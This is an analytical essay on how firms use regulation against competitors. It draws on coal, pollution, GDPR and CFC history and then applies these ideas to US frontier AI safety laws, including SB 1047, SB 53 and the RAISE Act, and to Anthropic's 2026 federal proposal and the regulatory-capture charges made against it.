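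*Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a contestant's motivation, which is how much it values winning, from its strength, which is how much its effort achieves. It reviews work in which greater strength makes up for weaker motivation. So a competitor with little to gain from an attack but close ties to the regulator can be as dangerous as one with a lot to gain and no connections.

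Competitors can also free-ride on each other's lobbying. Bonardi (2011) notes in *Corporate political resources and the resource-based view of the firm* that companies benefit from a policy whether or not they lobbied for it. If four competitors would each gain $15 million from excluding the developer but don't coordinate, together they spend only as much as one company with $15 million at stake. A developer should probably worry more about one close competitor than about general hostility in its industry.

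### When a promise attracts allies

A promise can also attract supporters. The grid operators' union, for example, would have good reason to defend one that keeps operators on duty.

Bonardi, Hillman and Keim argue in *The Attractiveness of Political Markets* that companies do best on issues few people follow. Most voters sensibly don't study the details of procurement or licensing, because doing so takes time and one person's view won't change the result. When an issue becomes important enough to feature in elections, the press makes information easy to get and more groups take part. Officials then have a harder time, because helping one group is likely to anger another. An attacker would therefore prefer a quiet change in contract terms to a public argument. A developer that expects public sympathy would prefer the public argument, and it can rally people more easily around a short, clear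 promise than a long safety policy. But the publicity can also mobilize the other side, such as customers who want cheaper electricity.

Allies may not add much to the developer's defense. Corchón analyzes contests between groups whose members decide separately how much to contribute. If each unit of effort is as hard as the last, supporters who care less than the developer does will leave all the effort to the developer. If the first efforts are easy and later ones harder, as with letters and phone calls, a larger group does more in total even though each member does less. That result assumes that every member gets the full benefit of winning, which fits a fight over a principle better than a fight over one company's sales. Supporters may well write letters to defend a rule about human operators, but fewer will do so to protect the developer's revenue.

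### Attacks by rivals

Much of the research on how companies use politics against competitors treats a company as a collection of resources, such as patents, staff, contracts and reputation. Competitors can't easily copy some of these, but they can look for substitutes. McWilliams, Van Fleet and Cory (2002), in *Raising Rivals’ Costs Through Political Strategy*, argue that a company can use politics to block those substitutes and profit more from the resource it has. For example, a developer that had paid for licenses to millions of books would gain from a rule that stopped competitors from training on free text. A reputation for safety is also hard to copy, but in this case a competitor without one might try to make it a liability by persuading officials that cautious suppliers are difficult to work with.

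Taxi companies used a similar tactic against Uber. Speed was one of Uber's advantages, and some taxi companies asked regulators to make its drivers wait a minimum time before picking up a passenger (Minor and Patnaik, 2023, *Using non-market actors as strategic “weapons” to increase firm performance*). Uber responded by hiring more lobbyists and a former adviser to President Obama. It won in Washington, D.C., but France and Germany outlawed some of its services. The success of such an attack depends a good deal on how the target responds.

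Better evidence comes from mergers. *Acquisitions’ Competitive Threat and Antitrust Lobbying by Targets’ Rivals* (Testoni, Zhang and Shi, 2024) studied deals between US public companies from 2008 to 2020. When competitors of the company being bought lobbied the antitrust agencies after the announcement, the deal was less likely to close and took longer if it did. The association was weaker when the buyer also lobbied, as the contest model would predict. For example, when the biotechnology company Illumina agreed to buy Pacific Biosciences for $1.2 billion, Pacific Biosciences’ competitor Thermo Fisher lobbied against the deal. The FTC challenged the purchase, the companies abandoned it, and Thermo Fisher then stopped lobbying the agency.

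The timing makes Thermo Fisher's motive fairly clear, but it doesn't show that the FTC was wrong. The broader pattern has a similar weakness, since competitors may lobby hardest against deals that regulators would have blocked anyway.

Minor and Patnaik also studied an attacker that was not a competitor. In 2012 the hedge fund Pershing Square bet $1 billion that the share price of Herbalife, a dietary supplement company, would fall. It then campaigned to have regulators investigate Herbalife as a pyramid scheme. Its consultants helped organize letters from politicians, community groups and ordinary citizens, some of whom later could not remember writing them. Minor and Patnaik compared Herbalife's share price with the wider market around 21 moves by the two sides, and found that the fund's attacks significantly reduced the share price. Herbalife defended itself in part by raising its federal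 lobbying spending from $560,000 in 2012 to almost $2 million in 2014, but it became harder for the company to sway officials over time.

Pershing Square's bet could pay off before any regulator reached a decision, because investors reacted to the risk. But in the contest model, the attacker gains only if officials act. An AI developer's customers might also leave at the first sign of official hostility. If so, the model understates the danger.

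### When the official starts it

Unlike the cases above, in which a company went to the government, *rent extraction* starts with an official who threatens a company with costs to get something from it. McChesney (2002) argues in *“Pay to Play” Politics Examined, with Lessons for Campaign-Finance Reform* that many political payments that look like purchases of favors are really made to avoid harm.

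McChesney's example is a proposed tax of $1 on a six-pack of beer. Brewers, like the established firms in the 1984 bidding model, have already paid for their plants and have a return to protect. To get the tax withdrawn, they would pay legislators up to what it would cost them. If they pay and the tax is withdrawn, the brewers are poorer even though the law hasn't changed. Legislators' names for such proposals include "milker bills" and, in Illinois, "fetcher bills", because they fetch contributions.

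AI developers are in a similar position to the brewers. They spend heavily on training and computing equipment before they sell anything, then need years of sales to recover the money. The payment can also take forms other than cash. McChesney mentions political endorsements, keeping a plant open and staying silent about a bill. Dropping a safety commitment could be another. If dropping it costs the developer less than the $61 million it expects to lose in a fight, an official can get the commitment dropped without carrying out the threat.

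McChesney adds that organized groups are easier to pressure. The National Rifle Association collects money from millions of gun owners, so legislators can bargain with one organization instead of each owner. A single company with a published promise is even easier to pressure, since an official knows whom to call and what to ask for.

The theory is plausible, but it can also fit cases where no extraction took place. McChesney cites statistical studies of bills that legislators proposed and then withdrew, but much of his evidence is anecdotal. He uses it to argue against limits on campaign contributions. He counts threats to control prescription drug prices as extraction, but a legislator who sincerely wanted cheaper medicine and lost to the industry's lobbyists would leave the same record of a threat, heavy contributions and no law.

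### Telling the explanations apart

An official may also object to a promise because it is bad policy. Utilities might have good reasons for wanting models that can run a grid overnight, and a regulator who agrees with them is not doing a competitor's bidding or extorting the firm. Some observations would help distinguish these three explanations.

| What to check | Attack by a rival | Extraction by an official | Ordinary policy dispute |
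|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | A competitor lobbied before officials showed any interest | An official made a threat that no competitor had asked for | Officials had raised the issue before the company made its promise |
| What ends the pressure | The company loses the business the competitor wanted | The company hands over what the official asked for | Evidence, a compromise on the rule, or a vote |
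| How similar companies fare | Those that don't compete with the attacker are left alone | Those that give in are left alone | All get the same treatment, with or without a promise |
| How far the penalty reaches | As far as the markets where the attacker sells | Well beyond the matter in dispute | No further than the matter in dispute |

The last row needs care. A utility that dislikes the developer's terms can buy from someone else, which is an ordinary disagreement between buyer and seller. A threat to bar the developer from all government work unless it changes its terms looks more like extraction. But an official may have a real reason for a wide ban, such as a fear that the developer will switch off its models during an emergency. It would then matter whether the official had evidence for that fear and held other suppliers to the same standard.

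Explanations can also overlap. Senator Edward Markey asked two federal agencies to look into Herbalife after his staff had met people associated with Pershing Square, and his office apparently had not checked some of the allegations independently. The senator may have been sincere, so examining his motives would have missed the hedge fund's part. McChesney describes a 1987 bill to curb speculation in financial futures. A colleague told its sponsor that it was shaping up as a "fetcher bill", one that draws money from its opponents. The sponsor may have been sincere too, while other legislators collected money from the traders who wanted the bill stopped.

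A competitor may gain from a regulator's action without having sought it. Studies cited by Testoni and colleagues found that competitors' shares tend to rise when an antitrust agency challenges a merger. Lobbying records can help show whether a competitor acted first, though a record that a company contacted an agency doesn't necessarily show what it asked for.

The clearest evidence would come from a company that dropped its safety commitment. If officials then lifted the penalty while the company's other terms stayed the same, the commitment was probably the reason for the penalty. A competitor that still lobbied to exclude the company was probably using the commitment only as a convenient argument.

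## What earlier industries show

Older industries have records long enough to show what happened after a costly rule took effect. The American coal industry has one of the fullest records, and it was one of the first examples used in the theory of raising rivals' costs.

### Coal wages and small mines

In 1950 the United Mine Workers signed a national wage agreement with the large coal companies. James Pennington and his partners, who ran a small mine in Tennessee, later claimed that the agreement was part of a plot to get rid of mines like theirs. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1965 summary of their allegations, the union gave up trying to limit working hours and accepted machines that would put miners out of work. In return it got higher wages and larger payments into its welfare fund, and it agreed to demand both from every mine, including those that couldn't afford the machines.

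Oliver Williamson modeled such a deal in a 1968 article, *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry*. Henderson (1976) explains in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* that large mines rely more on machinery and small mines more on labor, so a raise adds more to the cost of a ton at a small mine. If a ton takes half an hour of labor at a large mine and an hour at a small one, a $1 hourly raise costs the large mine 50 cents a ton and the small mine $1. That ratio of 2 would just pass the 1.83 threshold in the heater market. Henderson objected that the large companies would still have to hold back their own output to get a monopoly price, which is hard with so many of them. He thought the welfare fund held back output for them, because every union mine paid it a fixed sum per ton.

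But small, mostly non-union underground mines grew relative to larger ones. By Henderson's figures, they produced 8 percent as much coal as the larger mines in 1954 and 18 percent as much in 1963. Many owners avoided the higher wages. When the Labor Department set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to the federal government, some owners turned the plant where they screened their coal into a separate company. That company sold the coal and paid its few workers the required wage, while the mine went on paying less.

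A jury awarded Pennington's company $90,000, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a union could break antitrust law by agreeing with one group of employers to impose wages on another, but it did not decide whether this union had done so. *Lewis v. Pennington* (1966), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, records the arguments at the retrial. The small operators accused West Kentucky Coal, which the union had helped finance, of underbidding them for sales to the Tennessee Valley Authority. The union answered that West Kentucky's coal did not compete at the power plants that bought the small operators' coal. According to CompFox's *Lewis v. Pennington*, a case summary, the judge found too little evidence for the antitrust claims but held the union liable to two companies for violence and intimidation. Williamson's mechanism is plausible, but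 the case that inspired it is poor evidence that anyone used it successfully.

### Coal safety laws

Safety law had a much clearer effect. In 1966 Congress made small mines subject to federal safety rules that large mines already followed. The union and large operators lobbied for the change, and small non-union operators lobbied against it. Henderson estimated that about 2,500 small mines left the industry in response.

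Henderson's evidence of intent is mostly a pattern of behavior. The union and large companies had already petitioned for the federal minimum wage. In 1958 they agreed that the companies would not buy coal from mines with worse terms than the union's, and in 1964 they put a charge of 80 cents a ton on non-union coal, which the federal labor board ruled illegal. Henderson thought they then turned to safety because "being against safety is like being against motherhood." Share prices give his argument only mixed support. Shares in the few listed coal companies did worse than the wider market would have predicted while Congress considered the 1966 law, and better while it considered another in 1969.

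But small mines were more dangerous. In the early 1960s, mines with fewer than five workers had 1.94 deaths per million hours worked, compared with 0.84 in mines with 250 or more. Henderson estimated that the 1966 law prevented about 20 deaths and 400 other injuries a year in the smallest mines. He valued each death avoided at $176,000, a figure that also covered some injuries, and put the total benefit at no more than $3.5 million a year. An annual loss of $1,400 for each mine that closed would cancel that benefit, and he thought the law probably did more harm than good. US agencies now value a life at several times his figure, even after adjusting for inflation, and with their numbers the law's benefits might well exceed its costs.

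The 1969 law is harder to explain as an attack on rivals, because it also raised costs at large mines. In a survey of relatively large mines, companies estimated that the law had added roughly $2.00 to $3.50 a ton by 1973. Coal had sold for $5.62 a ton before the law. The looser rules for mines classed as free of explosive gas had helped small mines most, and large operators supported ending them. But large operators also opposed some of the law's requirements on dust, ventilation and roof supports. A company can evidently support one part of a safety law because it hurts competitors and oppose another because of its own costs, so we may learn little from its position on the whole bill.

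### Pollution rules and cotton dust

In *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* (1983), Pashigian compared 220 manufacturing industries after Congress tightened air and water pollution law in the early 1970s. He measured each industry's spending on pollution control as a share of value added (sales minus the cost of materials). That share ranged from 8.7 percent in copper production to less than 0.1 percent in industries such as book publishing.

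Between 1972 and 1977, the 20 industries with the highest pollution-control costs lost about 6 percent of their plants, even though the dollar value of their output grew faster than average. Small plants' share of the market in these industries rose from 25 percent in 1958 to 30 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977. Allowing for energy prices, market growth and new workplace safety rules, Pashigian estimated that the 1977 share would have been about 32 percent without the pollution rules. Small plants gained share in low-pollution industries over the same years, so a general decline of small plants can't explain the drop.

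Large plants may have been able to comply more cheaply. The rules were also stricter for new plants than for existing ones, which is roughly what the bidding model in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* would lead an established firm to ask for. Pashigian left open whether the owners of large plants had foreseen their advantage. He also didn't measure whether the surviving plants became more profitable, or what the cleaner air and water were worth. (And a small plant may belong to a very large company.)

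Share prices might show whether investors expected a rule to be profitable. Economists studied them for US limits on cotton dust in textile mills, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1981, and reached different conclusions. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, found an advantage for larger cotton firms. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, found no such advantage. They couldn't detect a significant effect on prices around any one of the main events in the rule's development. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose or to be unaffected, with a best estimate of a 23 percent fall in the market value of cotton firms.

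That disagreement is a reason to be careful with share-price evidence about AI laws. Prices move for many reasons, and investors may have anticipated a rule long before its announcement. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that a company had sought the rule. And because share prices don't measure benefits to others, such as the health of mill workers, a fall wouldn't show that the rule was bad.

### Europe's data protection law

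The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect and share personal data. Enforcement began on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018, appearing to the sites as a visitor from France. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors.

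A week after the deadline, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors, and three quarters of the drop had come within about two days of the deadline. Websites were more likely to keep the large vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. The concentration index for all vendors rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171 on a scale that goes up to 10,000. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase, and concentration among the other vendors fell.

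The timing is strong evidence that the law caused the initial change. But by the end of the year, both vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels. Among the four largest vendor categories, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, remained more concentrated, by 6.3 percent. Weak enforcement may partly explain the recovery, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which makes the law's longer-run effect harder to determine.

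Google could gain market share without having lower compliance costs than its competitors, because websites had to decide which vendors were worth the legal risk and may have thought a large one was safer or simply better. A bank choosing an AI model could reason the same way, so a safety law might favor well-known developers even if compliance cost every developer the same. The two formulas for profitable rules don't account for this effect on customers' choices.

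Johnson and colleagues did not test whether Google or Facebook wanted this result. France's data regulator later fined Google €250 million in two decisions over its use of cookies, so the law did not only benefit Google. The market in which Google gained share also shrank, at least at first. The study has no data on vendors' prices and doesn't put a value on privacy, so we can't tell from it whether people were better off.

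### Political ties and countermoves

*Using Political Connections to Raise Rivals' Costs (2024)* followed a panel of Pakistani firms and found that politically connected firms could raise their rivals' costs by influencing how those rivals depended on the government. The study is among the most direct tests of the idea. But firms don't acquire connections at random, so it relies on statistical adjustments to separate the effect of connections from other differences between firms. It also doesn't show whether the public gained or lost.

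The effect was weaker against rivals that could adapt easily or had more social legitimacy. An AI developer the public trusts might be harder to attack for the same reason, though a reputation in Pakistani business is quite different from a promise about AI safety.

American evidence suggests that companies respond to their competitors' political success. *Competitive Dynamics in the Political Marketplace* used 15 close special elections to Congress between 1990 and 2020. Because chance largely decides a close election, firms that gave money to a narrow winner should otherwise resemble firms that gave to a narrow loser. The study compared the competitors of these two groups, excluding competitors that had donated to either candidate. Over the next year, competitors of the winner's donors appointed about 1.4 more people with government experience per 100 boards than competitors of the loser's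 donors, an increase of about 41 percent relative to the average of 3.4.

The response was stronger in industries that competed harder for government sales. Winning donors increased their sales to the government compared with their competitors, which gave those competitors a reason to respond. But the result rests on only 15 elections, and it loses statistical significance when the sample is narrowed to margins within 1 percentage point (only two elections) or widened to margins within 10. The study supports the contest model's assumption that targets fight back. It doesn't show that the donors meant to hurt anyone, or that the new directors got laws changed.

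### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont publicly promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that its products were harmful, then spent years opposing limits on them. In 1986 it came out in favor of an international cap. The next year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production. In early March 1988, DuPont still told US senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping altogether. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

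People still disagree about why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. Skeptics point out that CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, while the substitutes were more expensive and took years of research, so limits would push customers toward products that fewer competitors could supply. DuPont's defenders reply that it had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and had none ready to replace most CFCs in 1986, when the scientific evidence was getting stronger. DuPont also had a defensive reason to want a treaty, because if the United States had acted alone, the company would have faced limits that its foreign competitors escaped.

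Any of these motives would have led DuPont to support a worldwide cap in 1986, so we can't infer its motive from that support. But we can judge the treaty without knowing the motive. The treaty greatly reduced emissions of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which was a large public benefit even if DuPont cared only about its profits.

DuPont's 1970s promise was also a safety commitment, but a weak one, because the company itself decided what counted as reputable evidence.

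### How closely these industries resemble AI

Frontier AI combines high fixed costs, rapid change and a small number of leading firms. None of these older industries had all three.

| Industry | Fixed costs | Pace of change | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, 1950s and 1960s | Low for a small mine | Slow | Thousands |
| High-pollution manufacturing, 1970s | High, especially for new plants | Mostly slow | About 94 companies in an average industry |
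| CFCs, 1980s | High for substitutes | Slow until governments acted | A few large producers |
| Web technology, 2018 | Lower than in heavy industry | Fast | 165 vendors in advertising alone |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Very fast | Five or six leaders, with others close behind |

The CFC industry is probably the closest match to AI in costs and number of firms. The comparison works best for a rule that pushes customers toward a safer product that only a few companies know how to make. It works less well for a testing requirement, because every developer would still sell much the same product as before.

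Web technology changes at a pace closer to AI's, and overall concentration in that market returned to normal within about seven months. An AI law could have a similarly brief effect if developers keep overtaking each other. But the comparison fails if a developer leaves the market. A website can add a dropped vendor back in an afternoon, while a company that has stopped training frontier models would need a lot of money and time to return.

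The most dramatic figure, the coal safety law's 2,500 mines, is a poor guide to how many AI companies a law might close. Most of those mines were tiny, and coal from one was a good substitute for coal from another. In AI, losing a single leading developer could matter more than losing hundreds of small firms.

Pashigian's findings on factories are a reason to look closely at how a law treats newcomers. An AI law that exempted models already on sale, or let established developers keep using older and cheaper tests, would impose higher costs on companies that had not yet entered the market. Safety might justify that difference, but only if there were reason to think an old model was less dangerous than a new one with the same abilities.

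## Frontier safety laws and the charge of regulatory capture

The AI safety laws that American states have passed so far put their heaviest duties on the largest developers and spare most newcomers from them. This is roughly the reverse of the pollution rules of the 1970s, which were strictest for new plants. Critics still call the AI laws regulatory capture, mostly with Anthropic in mind, because it campaigned for the laws while much of Silicon Valley fought them.

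### From licensing to SB 1047

When Altman asked Congress in May 2023 to regulate AI, OpenAI wanted the government to license powerful models. Licensing fits Stigler's theory better than any later proposal, because a newcomer that can't get a license can't compete at all. Fortune (2024) reported that many people were suspicious of the request, and some worried that regulation would favor a few large developers. Congress held many hearings but passed nothing, so it never decided which companies would need a license or what the penalty would be for operating without one.

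California came closer to a law with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations that make up training). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before training began. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor and, before release, assess whether the model could cause critical harm. If a model caused deaths or damage, or posed an imminent danger, the state could have fined its developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model at the cost threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

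Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that July that it did not support the bill as written. It objected most to letting the state sue a company over its safety plan before any harm had occurred, and to creating an agency with broad powers and no experience of building models. It argued that companies should write their own plans, publish them honestly, and share liability if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, the removal of a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, and a way for the state to raise the bill's thresholds over time so that the law would cover fewer models.

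Legislators adopted many of these changes. Developers were divided over the bill, as Posner's airlines were. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day, arguing that frontier models raise national security questions that belong to the federal government. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The Markup (2024) counted Meta, Microsoft and Google among the bill's opponents and reported that they had sent lawmakers lengthy letters. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill but described the decision as a tough call.

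Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. One of his reasons for rejecting the bill was therefore its exemption for small developers, which is the usual defense against the charge of regulatory capture.

### The laws that passed

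Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking the publishing and reporting rules.

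The law sets no standard that a framework must meet. Before it passed, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic is the only frontier developer listed as a supporter in the Assembly committee's summary. Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless amended.

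New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes removed the audit requirement and most of the penalties, which had been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic supported the RAISE Act, as it had California's law.

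| Measure | Who has the full duties | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, risk assessment, outside audit | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
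| RAISE Act (signed 2025) | Roughly the same companies as SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic's federal proposal (2026) | Developers above 10^25 operations and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Tests for four kinds of risk, outside evaluation, security program | Fines that rise with global revenue, possible bans on release |

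*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, shows that the strictest state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. Illinois is a partial exception because its SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026, requires outside evaluations.

### Anthropic's federal proposal

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much more than publication. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would publish a review of the report.

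A federal agency could then act against a developer that skipped these steps, hired an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies would range from fines to a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presented these powers as options, along with ways to limit them. In one version, the agency would have to go to court for every remedy and could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk.

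OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days earlier. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats as the sharpest difference between the two plans. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's ideas would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

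### The case for calling it capture

The best-known accusation came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. After Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming, Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and that it was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller firms, and that startups were among its most important customers.

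Others had set out the argument in more detail. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the investment firm, told Wiener that SB 1047's $100 million threshold meant little, because several AI startups had already raised more than that to train models. Large companies have "armies of lawyers", it wrote, while startups spend most of their money on computing power and would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also thought the bill favored closed models, because anyone who modified a covered open model could become subject to the law. In Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, the complaint was that Amodei's opposition to a federal ban on state AI laws would leave Anthropic with less competition. (A Cato Institute fellow whom the magazine interviewed objected to fifty separate transparency laws but liked the idea of a national one.)

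Niels Provos, a security engineer who develops open-source software, makes the most careful version of the charge in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026). He notes that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators, lawyers and detailed model reports, so a law requiring these before a model's release would turn an expense into an advantage. He argues that Anthropic's real competition comes from cheap open-weight models. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, costs $1.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.40 per million of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Provos allows that Anthropic may be sincere, but he thinks the rules would protect its high prices whatever its motives.

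Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist, rejects the word "capture" but not the accusation. He argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that big business doesn't need to capture the regulations because it is their "father".

Carney has a point about where the rules came from. The published frameworks that SB 53 requires closely resemble policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already adopted voluntarily, and the bill's preamble describes such policies as industry best practice. Anthropic also published a model transparency law in 2025 to influence the debate. Sacks's claim about responsibility is weaker. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, it drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned, and states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects. Still, WIRED describes Anthropic's campaign for frontier safety laws as a coordinated push in the states,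 and the campaign probably made some difference.

Industry influence also seems to have weakened these laws more than it strengthened them. Both the California and New York laws lost their audit requirements after opposition, and penalties fell by 90 percent. That may well count as capture in the ordinary sense, but rules that require little of anyone can't do much to raise rivals' costs.

### Three common defenses

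Supporters of these laws answer that small firms are exempt. This is a strong answer for SB 53. Exempting small firms fits badly with the 1984 bidding model, in which newcomers are the cheapest and most useful firms to burden. A sponsor following that model would probably not have asked California for the power to raise the thresholds. The exemption is less reassuring in Anthropic's federal proposal. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state policy, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the threshold. In response, the magazine named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars and could plausibly meet it before long.

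Another defense is that the duties match what large developers already do, so the laws add little to anyone's costs, including rivals'. But Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that some companies had no safety policy and that others were vague about theirs. The duties would be new work for those companies. Requiring that work is arguably the purpose of such a law, but it's also how the heater company gained from the compulsory valve. We would need to know how much the rule costs each company to decide which description is more useful.

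Supporters also say that the law binds the company sponsoring it. This is their weakest argument, because Hviid and Olczak showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs as much as its rivals' costs, or more. But their result requires at least one competitor to leave the market or stay out of it, and that condition is hard to meet here.

### What compliance might cost

SB 53 includes no estimate of compliance costs, so we can only guess roughly from the duties it lists. A large developer needs people to write the framework and review it each year, prepare a report for each model, summarize internal risks (every three months unless it proposes another schedule), watch for incidents and run an anonymous channel for employees. If this takes 5 to 25 full-time staff at $400,000 each per year, including overhead, it would cost $2 million to $10 million a year. This estimate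 leaves out most of the cost of safety tests, because the law lets each company decide which ones to run.

Complying with Anthropic's proposal would cost more, mainly because of outside evaluation, more frequent reports and stronger security. Suppose compliance takes the equivalent of 50 to 150 staff, or $20 million to $60 million a year. The table compares this burden for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a challenger that has just passed $500 million, and a lab that has no revenue and spends $1 billion a year on research.

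| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in revenue | 0.01–0.05% of revenue | 0.1–0.3% of revenue |
| $500 million in revenue | 0.4–2% of revenue | 4–12% of revenue |
| No revenue, $1 billion in research spending | Only the lighter duties | 2–6% of research spending |

The staffing numbers are guesses and could be several times too high or too low. The ratio between the first two rows is more reliable. If compliance costs both companies the same amount, the challenger pays 40 times as large a share of its revenue, so the critics are right that, among the companies covered, these rules weigh more heavily on the smaller ones. The true gap is probably narrower, since a company with more models and employees has more to report.

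Even the high estimate for SB 53 is small compared with the cost of competing. A company that has just trained a $100 million model is unlikely to leave the market over $10 million a year, unless it was close to giving up anyway. Some companies might find it cheaper to risk the fine, since the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Anthropic's proposal could matter more. A lab with $500 million in revenue and heavy losses would notice an extra $60 million a year, although a serious competitor at that level would presumably have to pay for much of the security work regardless.

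Nearly all these costs are fixed, so SB 53 should not affect prices as long as every developer stays in the market. In that case, the theory offers little support for the idea that Anthropic backed it for profit.

Two features of the other measures come closer to raising marginal cost. Under SB 1047, a developer's liability for catastrophic misuse would probably have grown with the number of people using its model. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act against a model that remained dangerous despite its safeguards, so a developer might have to screen every answer with a second model. Anthropic already has safeguards, so its own costs might hardly change. That would make the profit condition fairly easy to meet. I suspect this is the critics' best economic argument, although they mostly talk about paperwork.

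Open-weight developers might be unable to comply however much they spend. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that they often can't monitor how people use their models, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often cheaply. A large American company whose open model failed an evaluation might have to stop releasing it openly. But neither GLM's developer nor the Chinese company behind the Kimi models seems to meet the financial test now, as Provos concedes. The current version of the proposal would therefore be a poor way to attack cheap Chinese competitors, since it would bind OpenAI and Google instead.

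Delaying a release would cost a company more than the paperwork. If a company earning $500 million a year had to hold back a new model for 30 days, and none of its customers would pay for the old one in the meantime, it would lose about $41 million. A company earning $20 billion a year would lose about $1.6 billion, also about 8 percent of its annual revenue. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator reviews a periodic report, so companies wouldn't need government approval before every release, but a ban after a failed evaluation could last much longer than a month.

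### If the threshold moves

The law's thresholds matter at least as much as its duties, because a rule that exempts challengers today could cover them later. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer training models with just under 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. Ball also concluded that a fixed threshold eventually covers smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

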